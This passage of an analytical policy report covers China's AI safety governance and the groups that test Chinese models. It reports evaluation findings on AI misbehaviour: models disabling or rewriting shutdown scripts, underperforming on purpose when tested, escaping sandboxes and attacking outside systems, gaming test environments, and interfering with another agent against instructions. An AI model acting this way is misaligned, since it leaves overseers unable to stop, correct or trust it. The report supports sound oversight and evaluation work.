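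Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* is more skeptical about the professors' influence. It argues that the government has become much more cautious about AI rules, while academics continue to debate intensely, often with little apparent effect on policy. The history of China's proposed AI law supports this. Two groups of legal scholars have written complete model laws, but the legislature has not treated a comprehensive law as urgent. Warnings about loss of control have had more effect, perhaps because adding a paragraph to a voluntary framework places almost no burden on companies.

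### The making of CnAISDA

The campaign's most visible product is the China AI Safety and Development Association. Until June 2024, China had shown no sign of creating a counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. That month the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence held a panel on safety at its annual conference. Max Tegmark, an American physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, spoke there, and several Chinese panellists responded with enthusiasm for a Chinese institute.

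While rival groups competed to host the Chinese institute, websites appeared that claimed to represent it. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. In September he showed the United Nations a slide about a research network with a different name, which he presented as roughly equivalent to an AI safety institute.

CnAISDA launched in February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Fu Ying announced there, and in the *South China Morning Post*, that it was China's equivalent of the foreign AI safety institutes, though its website doesn't mention her. The association's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Its members include the expected universities and laboratories, but also the China Center for Information Industry Development, a body under the industry ministry that has done little work on AI and tests products for the military industry. Singer and colleagues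 suggest that the center may be there to provide support services, or to speak for economic development in a group with many people focused on safety.

By combining existing institutions, the government avoided choosing a winner among them. The association mainly represents China in international discussions, and it also advises the government. Its launch document proposes putting the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, with the safety institutes actively supporting it. The document also calls for early-warning thresholds for AI that could cause a catastrophe or threaten human existence, and for the ability to stop dangerous models from spreading. This was closer to the original British idea than the plans of democracies such as France and India, which had announced their own counterparts a few weeks earlier without discussing whether advanced AI might be hard to control.

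The government's motives were probably more mixed than Yao's or Zeng's. Safety comes before development in the association's English name but after it in the Chinese name. Singer and colleagues think officials supported the association mostly because they wanted to take part in global discussions. If so, CnAISDA is good evidence that the professors could get an institution approved, but much weaker evidence that the leadership shares their fears.

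### Loss of control in the TC260 frameworks

Changes in official thinking are easier to follow in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 has published every September since 2024. The framework is voluntary but has official backing. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 wrote the latest version under the guidance of the CAC, and that the drafters included the CAC's data and technology centre, research institutes and companies.

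In the 2024 version, TC260 already wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that obtained resources by itself, replicated, became self-aware and competed with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

Framework 2.0, released in September 2025, added that a sudden, unexpectedly large jump in intelligence might come before AI's search for resources and power. TC260 also adopted a new principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website later explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that TC260 described recent progress in AI as "beyond expectation" in the framework's preface.

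*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) also finds a deeper treatment of catastrophic risk in version 2.0. One warning in that version concerns a loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, meaning that people could obtain and misuse that knowledge. Official Chinese texts use the same word, *shikong* (失控), for this and for an AI that people can no longer stop, so counting how often the word appears can be misleading.

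TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) now treats part of the danger as current. Its preface states that AI has already begun to accelerate its own development, through models that learn, optimise and improve recursively. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of that development will exceed what humans can foresee and control.

The drafters also cite evidence from industry reports, which is more useful to an engineer than a paragraph about self-awareness. The reports describe models that rewrote or disabled their shutdown scripts. Others did badly on purpose when they recognised a test, or broke into real outside systems to improve their scores. The drafters list such behaviour among the inherent defects of models, alongside hallucination (making things up), and conclude that it threatens people's ability to interrupt a model and the validity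 of safety tests.

The remedies have moved more slowly. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a paper on what governments should do in an AI emergency, notes that TC260 called for "consensus-based guidelines" on catastrophic risks. In September 2026 TC260 was still calling for research into such guidelines. The new version keeps the principle on loss of control, applies it to runaway agents, and asks for monitoring, warning and emergency response, the three measures the Politburo named in 2025. However, one sentence in its general principles makes innovation the "first priority" and describes risk prevention as the starting point and goal of governance. A company could quote the part about innovation to argue against a costly safeguard.

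In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies issued more detailed guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. They told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and listed "operational loss of control" as a security risk. They also called for users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

### What Xi and the regulator said in 2026

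Xi attended the World AI Conference for the first time in July 2026. He said that the authorities should closely watch both the risks inherent in AI and those that follow from its use, and that AI should "always remain under human control". Xue's committee had used nearly the same words in 2021. The committee may have persuaded Xi, but the phrase could also have reached him in other ways during those five years. Officials who want to spend money or time on the problem can now cite Xi, rather than a professor, to justify doing so.

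On 1 September Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity bureau, listed five kinds of AI risk at a press conference (Guangming Online, *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战*, 2026). She said the risk of an "extreme loss of control" had emerged and required high vigilance. She was referring to recent cases at several large technology companies, where agents under evaluation had got around their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and attacked real systems outside.

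Wang also said that AI had lowered the barrier to entry in biology and genetics. Concordia AI's newsletter treated this as a warning about AI-aided biological risk. It was a mild one, since Wang spoke of breaches of research ethics and didn't mention weapons or pandemics. Two weeks later a reporter asked the foreign ministry how China assessed the danger of AI-made bioweapons. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, didn't address bioweapons in the reply reported in Yicai's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？* (2026). He said that measures against loss of control had to keep pace with the technology, and pointed to the new TC260 framework.

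Wang's other items were technical unreliability, insecure agents, misuse and what she called "technological hegemony". Under misuse, she listed illegal and harmful content ahead of biological risks. Under hegemony, she accused unnamed countries of imposing export controls, spreading their values through training data, and publishing false test reports to discredit other countries' models. The regulator's list therefore includes catastrophic risk among many other concerns, some of them political.

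Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, emphasized politics even more. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports his warning, also in September, that hostile uses of AI could endanger China's political, institutional and ideological security. He named American models as a danger to critical infrastructure. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he wanted a comprehensive system to control AI risks quickly. Such a system might help prevent catastrophe, or it might mostly serve the security ministry's usual concerns.

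### How high the risk ranks

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, gave the clearest official ranking of AI risks in its November 2025 safety report. It ranked risks by their severity, their likelihood, and the maturity of the technology behind them. Severe harms that current systems already cause come first. Data leaks from chatbots are a medium priority because they are likely but less severe. Loss of control over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, is a medium-to-low priority. CAICT rated its severity very high but its near-term likelihood and technological maturity low, and recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

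The method partly counts the same fact twice. A disaster that needs a technology nobody has built loses points for being unlikely in the near term and again for the technology's immaturity, and severity can't make up for both. The ranking also predates the agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 and the escape of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, from a British testing sandbox that August. If CAICT applied its method again now, loss of control should rank higher. The report had no discussion of chemical, biological or nuclear risks, which surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president had publicly stressed their importance.

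Everyday regulatory work still tends to focus on content. CAICT itself observed that foreign tests emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators said much the same in July 2026. TC260 mentioned frontier risks only briefly in its 2025 guidelines for AI emergencies, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, although such risks would matter most in an emergency.

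The World Internet Conference of November 2025, which the CAC organises, showed a similar gap between experts and officials. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led a report there with about forty experts, which described risks to human survival and proposed international emergency procedures that could halt experiments and model deployment. The official summaries of the conference's opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and left out AI safety. Concordia AI concluded that experts, not political leaders, were still driving discussion of AI safety at the conference. Xi's speech eight months later suggests that this has begun to change at the top, though it doesn't show what ministries do day to day.

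### Did China borrow the agenda?

Much of the history supports the objection that Chinese institutions only repeat what foreign nonprofits have already said. An American nonprofit wrote the extinction statement that helped make the subject respectable, and the co-founder of another was present when Chinese scientists began to speak publicly about having their own institute. CnAISDA's launch document gives safety institutes the same three jobs that the British institute had set itself in 2023, which are evaluation, research and standards. In December 2024 an alliance of Chinese AI companies issued safety commitments, which seventeen firms signed. These were a domestic version of pledges that developers had made at a summit in Seoul that May.

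Even the evidence in Framework 3.0 looks largely foreign. TC260 doesn't name its sources, but the framework's example of a model rewriting its shutdown script closely resembles a 2025 experiment on OpenAI's o3 by Palisade Research, an American nonprofit. Apollo Research had already found models that deliberately underperform in tests.

The 2021 norms came two years before the extinction statement and Fu's principles came four years before it, but this is limited evidence that the concern arose independently of foreign nonprofits. The Future of Life Institute published its Asilomar principles, which also deal with human control of AI, in 2017, and Chinese scientists read English. Which came first is probably the wrong test anyway, because American nonprofits took many of their ideas from academics, and nobody says they therefore failed to set an agenda.

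A better test is whether Chinese interest fades when foreign interest does, and 2025 came close to being such a test. The Trump administration cancelled Biden's AI order within hours of taking office, and Vice President Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" at the Paris summit. China launched CnAISDA at the same summit, the Politburo spoke of unprecedented risks two months later, and Framework 2.0 had more about catastrophic risk than the previous version. So official Chinese interest doesn't simply follow that of Western governments. But Western nonprofits kept working throughout, so these events can't show what would happen without them.

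Some risk work also began in China. Chinese researchers have measured how readily AI agents replicate themselves, though METR, under an earlier name, had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 for that ability in 2023. Xiao Xi, an international relations scholar at Jilin University, has written at length about terrorists who strip the safeguards from a model to get help with dangerous biological materials. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, the central government called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent". According to AI Safety in China, the paper appears to be the first central government policy document to single out those risks. China had already co-hosted a workshop with the international body that enforces the chemical weapons ban, so this concern seems to have grown partly out of China's own diplomacy.

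Chinese experts also reject some foreign warnings. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, has warned that releasing ever more powerful open models could lead to catastrophe. Fu replied in her article on CnAISDA that open models may be easier to misuse, but their openness helps people find problems. Her answer suited Chinese companies, which lead in open models. TC260 was less reassuring in Framework 3.0, noting that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that the developer can't repair every copy.

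None of these examples shows a Chinese institution identifying a catastrophic risk before anyone abroad did. The objection is therefore right about where the concern began and where much of the evidence came from. It is weaker about the present, because enough Chinese scientists and officials now have their own reasons to keep the subject on the agenda. They still seem to need outsiders to find problems in particular models, and they may not be able to rely on such findings when the models are Chinese. A British government institute found Kimi K3 escaping its sandbox, and within weeks Wang was complaining about foreign test reports that smear other countries' technology.

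### What insiders can raise

What insiders have said about the size of the danger counts against the other objection, that they can raise only what leaders are ready to hear. Yao spoke of humanity's elimination at a state-backed conference in early July 2024, before the plenum had promised even an unspecified safety system. Zeng had warned of extinction a year earlier. Both kept their positions, and Zeng became head of a municipal safety institute. The professors also asked for a national institute without waiting for permission, expressing public enthusiasm for one a month before the plenum.

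Loss of control is an unusually easy danger for the Chinese leadership to accept. The blame falls on machines and, so far, mostly on American companies. The usual remedy is more supervision, which the Party likes anyway. The concern also fits the leadership's long-standing wish for "controllable" technology, so scientists can present work on it as an extension of existing policy. The leadership has been less receptive to expert proposals that demand more of it. CnAISDA got no power to test models, and China has not yet passed the AI law that some professors want.

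A proposal to slow development would be harder still. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as largely seeing AI as powerful but governable. Policymakers who believe this can agree with every warning in Framework 3.0 and still see no reason to delay a model. An independent nonprofit could argue publicly that AI is less governable than they think, whereas a professor on the committees can make that argument privately, and outsiders won't learn whether anyone did.

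In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Party's journal of theory, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, but it did not call for slower development. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in an outlet this authoritative. The post adds that some readers may take the article as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy.

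## Who tests Chinese models

Finding out whether a particular model would resist a shutdown or help someone make a weapon requires testing it, and in the West nonprofits do part of this work. In China the testers include a state laboratory, a ministry think tank and the developers themselves, who report to the regulator. Concordia AI also tests models, as does Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua.

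The value of a test depends on when it takes place, whether the tester names the model, and whether the tester has any power over the developer. A developer that allows testing before release can still fix the model easily. If the tester withholds the model's name, the company avoids embarrassment. Most testers cannot make a company act on what they find.

| Tester | Subject | Models and access | Who pays | Does the public learn the model's name? | After a bad result |
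|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Seven frontier risks in 2025, five in 2026 | Chinese and Western models already on the market | The laboratory, so mostly the state | Yes | Its framework calls for limits or a halt, but no developer has to comply |
| CAICT | Content, resistance to attack, coding, agents; frontier risks added in 2026 | Chinese models; in 2026, those that companies register | CAICT runs the tests; any fee for companies is unknown | Rarely | Probably no certificate |
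| Developers, for the CAC | Mostly content | Their own services, before launch | The developer | No | The CAC can withhold acceptance |
| Concordia AI's monitoring platform | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, loss of control | Released models from 15 developers, Chinese and Western | Concordia AI | Yes | Publicity |
| Concordia AI, for DeepSeek | The same four, plus manipulation | One DeepSeek model, three months after release | DeepSeek | Yes | Publicity |
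| Fangcun AI, on DeepSeek | The behaviour of AI agents | One DeepSeek model, through its public interface | Not DeepSeek | Yes | Publicity |

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework

In July 2025, during the World AI Conference, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which AI Frontiers describes as a detailed process for monitoring and managing risks. A tester following it first considers the setting where people would use a model, the likely source of a threat, and the abilities the model would need for the threat to become real. This analysis produces two kinds of threshold. Red lines are intolerable outcomes, and yellow lines are specific scenarios that could lead to them and serve as early warnings.

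The thresholds divide models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers may deploy green models routinely as long as they keep monitoring them. Yellow models need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, its developer should suspend deployment, development or both until the risk has come down. The scheme resembles the responsible scaling policies that METR proposed, but companies write those policies for their own models, while the laboratory used the framework to judge other developers' models.

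Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested 18 models. Eight were Chinese, all from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and ten came from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The tests covered seven risk areas, which were cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, self-replication, collusion between agents, and uncontrolled AI research, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims while it pursues another goal.

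No model crossed a red line, and none crossed even the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the green zone for self-replication and deception, though several reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were in the yellow zone. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion. The testers could not rule out that most models also belonged there for biology and chemistry, and wrote that they would need detailed threat modelling to claim more. They gave no zone for collusion because it doesn't depend on a model's abilities alone. They also found that safety scores on cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion were gradually falling in newer models.

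If most models were yellow for persuasion, the framework required controlled deployment for most of them. But 13 of the 18 were open, so anyone could already download them, and a developer can't control the deployment of copies on other people's computers. By the laboratory's standard, a good part of the market was already too loosely controlled, but the laboratory had no way to make anyone respond.

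The next version of the laboratory's report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., February 2026), covers 13 models, eight from six Chinese companies and five from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It updates five of the seven risk areas. It leaves out collusion and, more surprisingly, biology and chemistry, the area where the first report had been least able to draw a conclusion.

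Some of the new results are useful to engineers. In hacking exercises where a model has to break into a server and find a hidden piece of text, the models solved easy and medium tasks quickly, but they consistently failed tasks that needed long planning and were bad at recovering from their own errors. The team enlarged its collection of more realistic attack environments to 32. It also found that a model could become dishonest on unrelated subjects when only 1 to 5 per cent of its additional training data was flawed. One training method made models harder to manipulate, cutting the shift in their opinions by up to 62 per cent. Simple safety reminders gave only superficial protection to agents that had picked up bad habits from their own stored memories.

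The abstract of this second report doesn't mention zones and gives more space to countermeasures. That may help developers repair a model, but it is less helpful to an official who wants to know whether a model should be on sale.

The laboratory has also maintained its tests unevenly. In mid-2025, Jeffrey Ding checked three Chinese safety benchmarks for ChinAI's *Abandoned?* and found that Flames, which the laboratory had built with Fudan University to test models' values, had not changed since December 2023. SuperCLUE-Safety, from a Chinese benchmarking group, had not changed since January 2024. The laboratory's two large reports show that it had moved on to harder questions, but they came seven months apart, which is a long time for this technology.

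### What Concordia AI contributed

The laboratory probably didn't need Concordia AI to start testing for frontier risks. It already had OpenCompass, and one of its director's slides had ideas similar to METR's. It could test AI agents with Inspect, a free tool from the British AI Security Institute. Its researchers also followed their own principle for balancing safety and capability, the "AI-45° Law".

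The laboratory does, however, credit its joint framework with Concordia AI for its method of analysis and for the thresholds, called red and yellow lines, that connect a test score to a decision about deployment. The February 2026 report lists Shanghai AI Laboratory as the only institution at its head, and its abstract omits the zones these lines define. Perhaps the team only wanted to emphasise what was new, but the omission would also make sense if Concordia AI had cared most about the decisions. Without Concordia AI, the laboratory would probably have produced a long report of test scores, and quite possibly no rule for when a developer should stop.

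The laboratory is not clear evidence that state institutes can replace nonprofits, because it developed its best-known risk policy with the Chinese organisation that most resembles a nonprofit.

### CAICT's anonymous scores

CAICT has tested models more regularly. It launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024 with the industry alliance it leads, and Ding called it the clear standout of the three he reviewed because it released results every quarter. The first round included categories such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". In the last quarter of 2024, CAICT tested seven language models, and nine that also handle images, against various attacks. Its results for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination.

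Ding concluded at the time that the programme was shrinking. He later corrected himself in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), because he had missed a July 2025 test of coding models. CAICT had tested 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable", the safest category.

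CAICT usually anonymizes its results, but we can infer something about Alibaba's models from the totals. Nine of the models were Alibaba's and only four models overall were in the two safest categories, so at least five Alibaba models were medium or high risk. This doesn't help a software company choose between two particular models.

DeepSeek's R1 is one exception to the anonymity. CAICT and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, tested it and found that 6 per cent of its reasoning involved sensitive categories, which CAICT called a "new type of content security risk". In the same 2025 report, CAICT described a Chinese reasoning model whose rate of harmful output tripled when testers tried to induce it to misbehave, but identified it only as a domestic model released that year. Two examples are too few to establish a policy, but they are consistent with the regulators' older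 habit of treating content as the serious part of *anquan*.

Anonymity is defensible because companies register voluntarily for CAICT's 2026 tests, and fewer would if failure meant public disgrace. CAICT can still tell a company privately what is wrong, and CAICT's parent ministry can learn how the industry is doing overall. But customers and rival researchers can't put pressure on a company they can't identify, and nobody outside can check whether it fixed the fault.

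In February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0 of the benchmark, which Concordia AI considers its most comprehensive overhaul so far. It adds a category called frontier safety, which covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, as well as categories for AI agents and for particular industries, such as energy and finance. The first results of 2026 were for agents that run on personal devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The benchmark now covers the right dangers, but CAICT has so far published little about how Chinese models perform on them. The tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark, and Concordia AI could not tell when CAICT would test for the full range of frontier risks and publish the results.

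### Compulsory tests and the people who write the standards

The CAC requires developers to complete a safety assessment before a public launch, whereas they can ignore Shanghai AI Laboratory and decline to register with CAICT. The CAC process also covers far more tools than any voluntary tester does. By mid-2025 China's algorithm registry listed 3,739 generative AI tools, according to a count by the analyst Kendra Schaefer cited in ChinAI. A registry entry shows that officials accepted the tool but doesn't include test scores.

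These assessments have mostly concerned content, so the tests that the state enforces most strictly have the least to do with catastrophic risks. The easiest way to change this would be to revise the TC260 standards behind the assessments.

This makes TC260's new AI safety working group, WG9, somewhat important. Before March 2026, a group that also covered quantum computing and other new technologies handled most of TC260's work on AI safety. WG9 works only on AI safety, and its task includes proposing a structured system of safety standards. At its first meeting, its chair, Zhou Bowen, called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and suggested that countries might recognise each other's test results.

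TC260's priorities for 2026, published a few days later, were more ordinary: grading AI applications by risk, the maturity of companies' security, services that imitate a human companion, agent safety, guardrails, and data protection. Work on agents and guardrails could well reduce the risk of losing control of a system, but none of the six is a standard for deciding whether a frontier model is too dangerous to release. Concordia AI suggests watching whether the group updates TC260's January 2025 plan for safety standards, which was written for the first version of the governance framework.

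Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, argue that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open-weight models or track their spread. They don't think these models urgently need regulation yet, but they warn that a jump in capabilities could quickly change this. They want a permanent assessment centre that brings together companies, safety experts and regulators.

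The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance builds no models, so it could test the products of Shanghai AI Laboratory or any other developer without judging its own work. It has its own benchmark, ForesightSafety Bench, and in early 2026 it released a security audit tool for OpenClaw, an AI agent whose rapid spread in China had alarmed several government agencies. But the Asia Society's finding that no body in Beijing has clear authority to evaluate frontier risk applies to this institute too.

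### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI says it created its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform partly because occasional reports can't show whether models are becoming more dangerous. The platform repeatedly tests models from leading developers and gives each a Risk Index for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The index weighs a model's dangerous abilities against its safeguards, so a very capable model that reliably refuses dangerous requests can score lower than a weaker model that complies with them.

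*10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, which summarises the platform's first results, reports consistently low risk indices in all four areas for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models. Cyber risk in the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax families peaked early and then fell. Over the previous year the highest index on record rose by 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biology, 17 per cent for chemistry and 50 per cent for loss of control. Because a record high can never fall, these figures reflect the worst model yet released and are a poor guide to the typical one, though for catastrophic risk the worst model may be the one that matters.

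Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so it is hard to know how much credit an index should give for them. Two models with the same score may pose quite different dangers if users can download and alter only one of them.

The platform's reports in 2026 were more worrying. In May, AI Safety in China reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In July, Concordia AI launched a second version of the platform at the World AI Conference, and in August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Some of that rise may be due to the new version, if it uses harder tests or a different scale. Even so, the Shanghai findings that models fail at long plans are based on models available in January and may already be out of date.

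A small social enterprise is thus doing the regular public monitoring one might expect from a state institute with far more money. It names the models it covers, both Chinese and foreign, so readers can compare Chinese developers with their American competitors.

### Named tests of DeepSeek and an early look at Hy4

In late October 2026, Fangcun AI published the results of 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, a model released days earlier. *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, calls this an unusual public assessment of a domestic model by a Chinese group. Fangcun said it used DeepSeek's public interface and received no money, free computing or special access from the company.

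The model did better than earlier DeepSeek V4 systems in several tests, including scenarios about blackmail. But when warned of an imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests. The figure dropped to 2 per cent when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In another test, it stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, despite being told not to interfere with it. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use.

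A month later Concordia AI published an evaluation that DeepSeek itself had commissioned. The two had agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek had no right to review, change or block the findings. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares the August version of V4 Pro with its April predecessor, two other Chinese models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

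In the evaluation, V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were below those of the strongest open and closed models in all five areas, and it was substantially safer than its predecessor. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks and might make certain sensitive laboratory work easier for people who lack the knowledge. It had limited ability to copy or improve itself.

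Other results were unfavourable to the client. The model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 per cent of the relevant cases without added guardrails and in 12 per cent with them. When attackers tried to get around its safeguards, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails recovered 18 to 47 of those points, depending on the type of risk, but someone who downloads the model can run it without them. Concordia AI also found that the model frequently recognised some standard tests, including those about shutdown, and advised caution about the results.

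These two evaluations offer some evidence on whether a tester with ties to a developer would publish bad news. Fangcun, which took no money from DeepSeek, reported a shutdown figure of 39 per cent, and Concordia AI, which did, reported 40 per cent. The models and tests were different, so the near match is partly luck, but there is no sign that the fee softened Concordia AI's report. Commissioning the report was also fairly low-risk for DeepSeek, which presumably knew that the August version was an improvement. Stronger evidence would be a commissioned report concluding that a model should not have been released.

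DeepSeek may have had foreign regulators in mind. European officials use the term "systemic risk" for the dangers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and Concordia AI lists among its credentials that the European AI Office chose it for a workshop on requirements for outside evaluators. If foreign regulators were the reason, more Chinese companies that want European customers will probably pay for such tests.

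The evaluation came more than three months after V4 Pro's August release. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tencent, by contrast, worked with two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, to test its Hy4 model before release. The firms therefore had a chance to find problems while Tencent could still withhold the model. Tencent launched Hy4 on 4 November and planned to publish the weights and system cards, which describe a model and its tests, some days later (Tencent, 2026). *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the company had restricted the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training to "defensive" content.

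This is real pre-deployment access, and a Chinese company gave it without any known legal duty to do so. Such access is also rare. According to China Economic Review, leading Chinese developers had published test results at or before launch for only nine of 857 releases. Fangcun now has a working relationship with a company it might want to criticise, which it didn't have with DeepSeek when it tested V4.1 Flash. A comparable public report on a Tencent model would show whether that relationship makes any difference.

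### The laboratory that judges its competitors

Shanghai AI Laboratory has a more serious conflict of interest, because it also builds models. Its director, Zhou Bowen, co-wrote the February 2026 report on other companies' models and chairs WG9, where one of his deputies comes from CAICT. Their expertise is useful in a standards group, but few people are left to point out when a standard suits the testers or the laboratory's own products.

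The two risk reports contain no obvious favouritism. The laboratory named every model it evaluated, and in 2025 it put Chinese and Western models through the same tests. Neither report covers the laboratory's own InternLM models. This spares the laboratory the awkwardness of grading its own work, but it also means that readers can't see which zone those models belong in. DeepSeek had two models in the first report and none in the second. According to the second report, models were chosen to cover a range of sizes, types and versions from those available by the end of January 2026. An outsider can't tell whether DeepSeek's absence has a practical cause or reflects tact towards an important company.

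Under the same availability rule, the laboratory tests models that anyone can download or buy. Neither report gives any sign that it has seen another company's unreleased model, which fits Triolo's doubt, in Graylin and colleagues' collection, that the laboratory can legally demand one. Without that access, it would find that another company's model belongs in the red zone only after the release that the finding was supposed to prevent.

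Companies could invite the laboratory to test their models, as Tencent invited Alice and Fangcun. But a developer has good reason to refuse a tester that competes with it, because a thorough tester wants checkpoints and activation data that a rival would also like to see. A laboratory that builds models may therefore learn how to test them but be refused access to the ones that most need testing. The two Chinese developers known to have brought in outside testers in the autumn of 2026 both chose organisations outside the state laboratories. This is weak evidence that developers avoid competitors, since those testers may simply have been available or cheaper.

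The government could remove the obstacle by requiring companies to give an approved tester access to their models before release. It could add this rule to its existing registration process, and WG9 could write the standard. Shanghai AI Laboratory would be a poor choice of tester unless it stopped building frontier models or separated its testers from its developers. CAICT and the Beijing institute don't have this conflict of interest.

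### The limits of Western access

Conflicts between building AI models and judging them also arise outside China. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's models, though only the public ones.

Western nonprofits don't have a right to see unreleased models either. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the best access that any of them has made public. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and received confidential information about how the companies used them. The companies had to consent to this, and if one disliked the result and refused next time, METR could do little except report the refusal. Many other Western tests are much like Fangcun's. Stan notes that FAR.AI, an American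 research group, stress-tested V4 Pro and found its built-in safeguards brittle in high-risk areas.

The companies METR studied let it see more than Chinese developers have shown their testers. Concordia AI could test V4 Pro only by sending it questions and reading the answers, even though the developer was its client. METR could look at what agents were doing inside the companies, and concluded that they plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. The danger it described comes from models that a company uses internally, perhaps long before it sells them. Chinese developers presumably use their newest models internally too, but no published Chinese test has covered that use.

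## Who can criticise Chinese developers in public

Fangcun AI and Concordia AI published unflattering results about DeepSeek models in the autumn of 2026, and there are no reports that either was punished. But reporting a model's faults is the mildest kind of public criticism. Critics in China do this often, but they rarely accuse companies of breaking safety promises, and nobody seems to argue against releasing a model. The authorities silence some of those who criticise state policy.

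### Reporting a flaw in a named model

Chinese academics regularly report flaws in Chinese models. Researchers at Peking University found that the phrase "the distance between two paths in a tree" made DeepSeek's R1 reason without stopping, and that random garbled characters could have the same effect. ChinAI notes that CAICT repeated this finding in its November 2025 report, although CAICT keeps most of its own results anonymous.

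In April 2025 a team from China and Singapore tested five open models that reason about images as well as text, including one built on Alibaba's Qwen2. AI Safety in China reports that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, were 37 per cent more likely to work on these models than on the simpler models they came from. In some situations, such as questions about illegal activity, the models were up to 25 times worse. The team released its testing tools, so anyone can check the result.

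Researchers who publish such papers have to name the model, or nobody could repeat the experiment. They present the flaw as an engineering problem and don't accuse the company of wrongdoing. Developers write about their own products in much the same way. A recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder Liang Wenfeng, warns that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy" (cited in Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*).

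Fangcun's report on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was bolder because it reached the general public. Its researchers wrote that the model's "drive to finish the job can still override caution". They said the model was the most used on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models, in the week after its release. Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, said DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Fangcun doesn't seem to have lost business over the publicity, since it was probably testing Tencent's Hy4 at about the same time. That suggests critics need not fear for their income, but a firm that works with developers may find it easiest to criticise its partners' competitors.

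Concordia AI was blunt about a paying client. Besides the shutdown results, it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes looked up answers or exploited weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem. The model was also clearly worse than its rivals at avoiding persuasion on harmful topics.

### Saying that a company broke its promise

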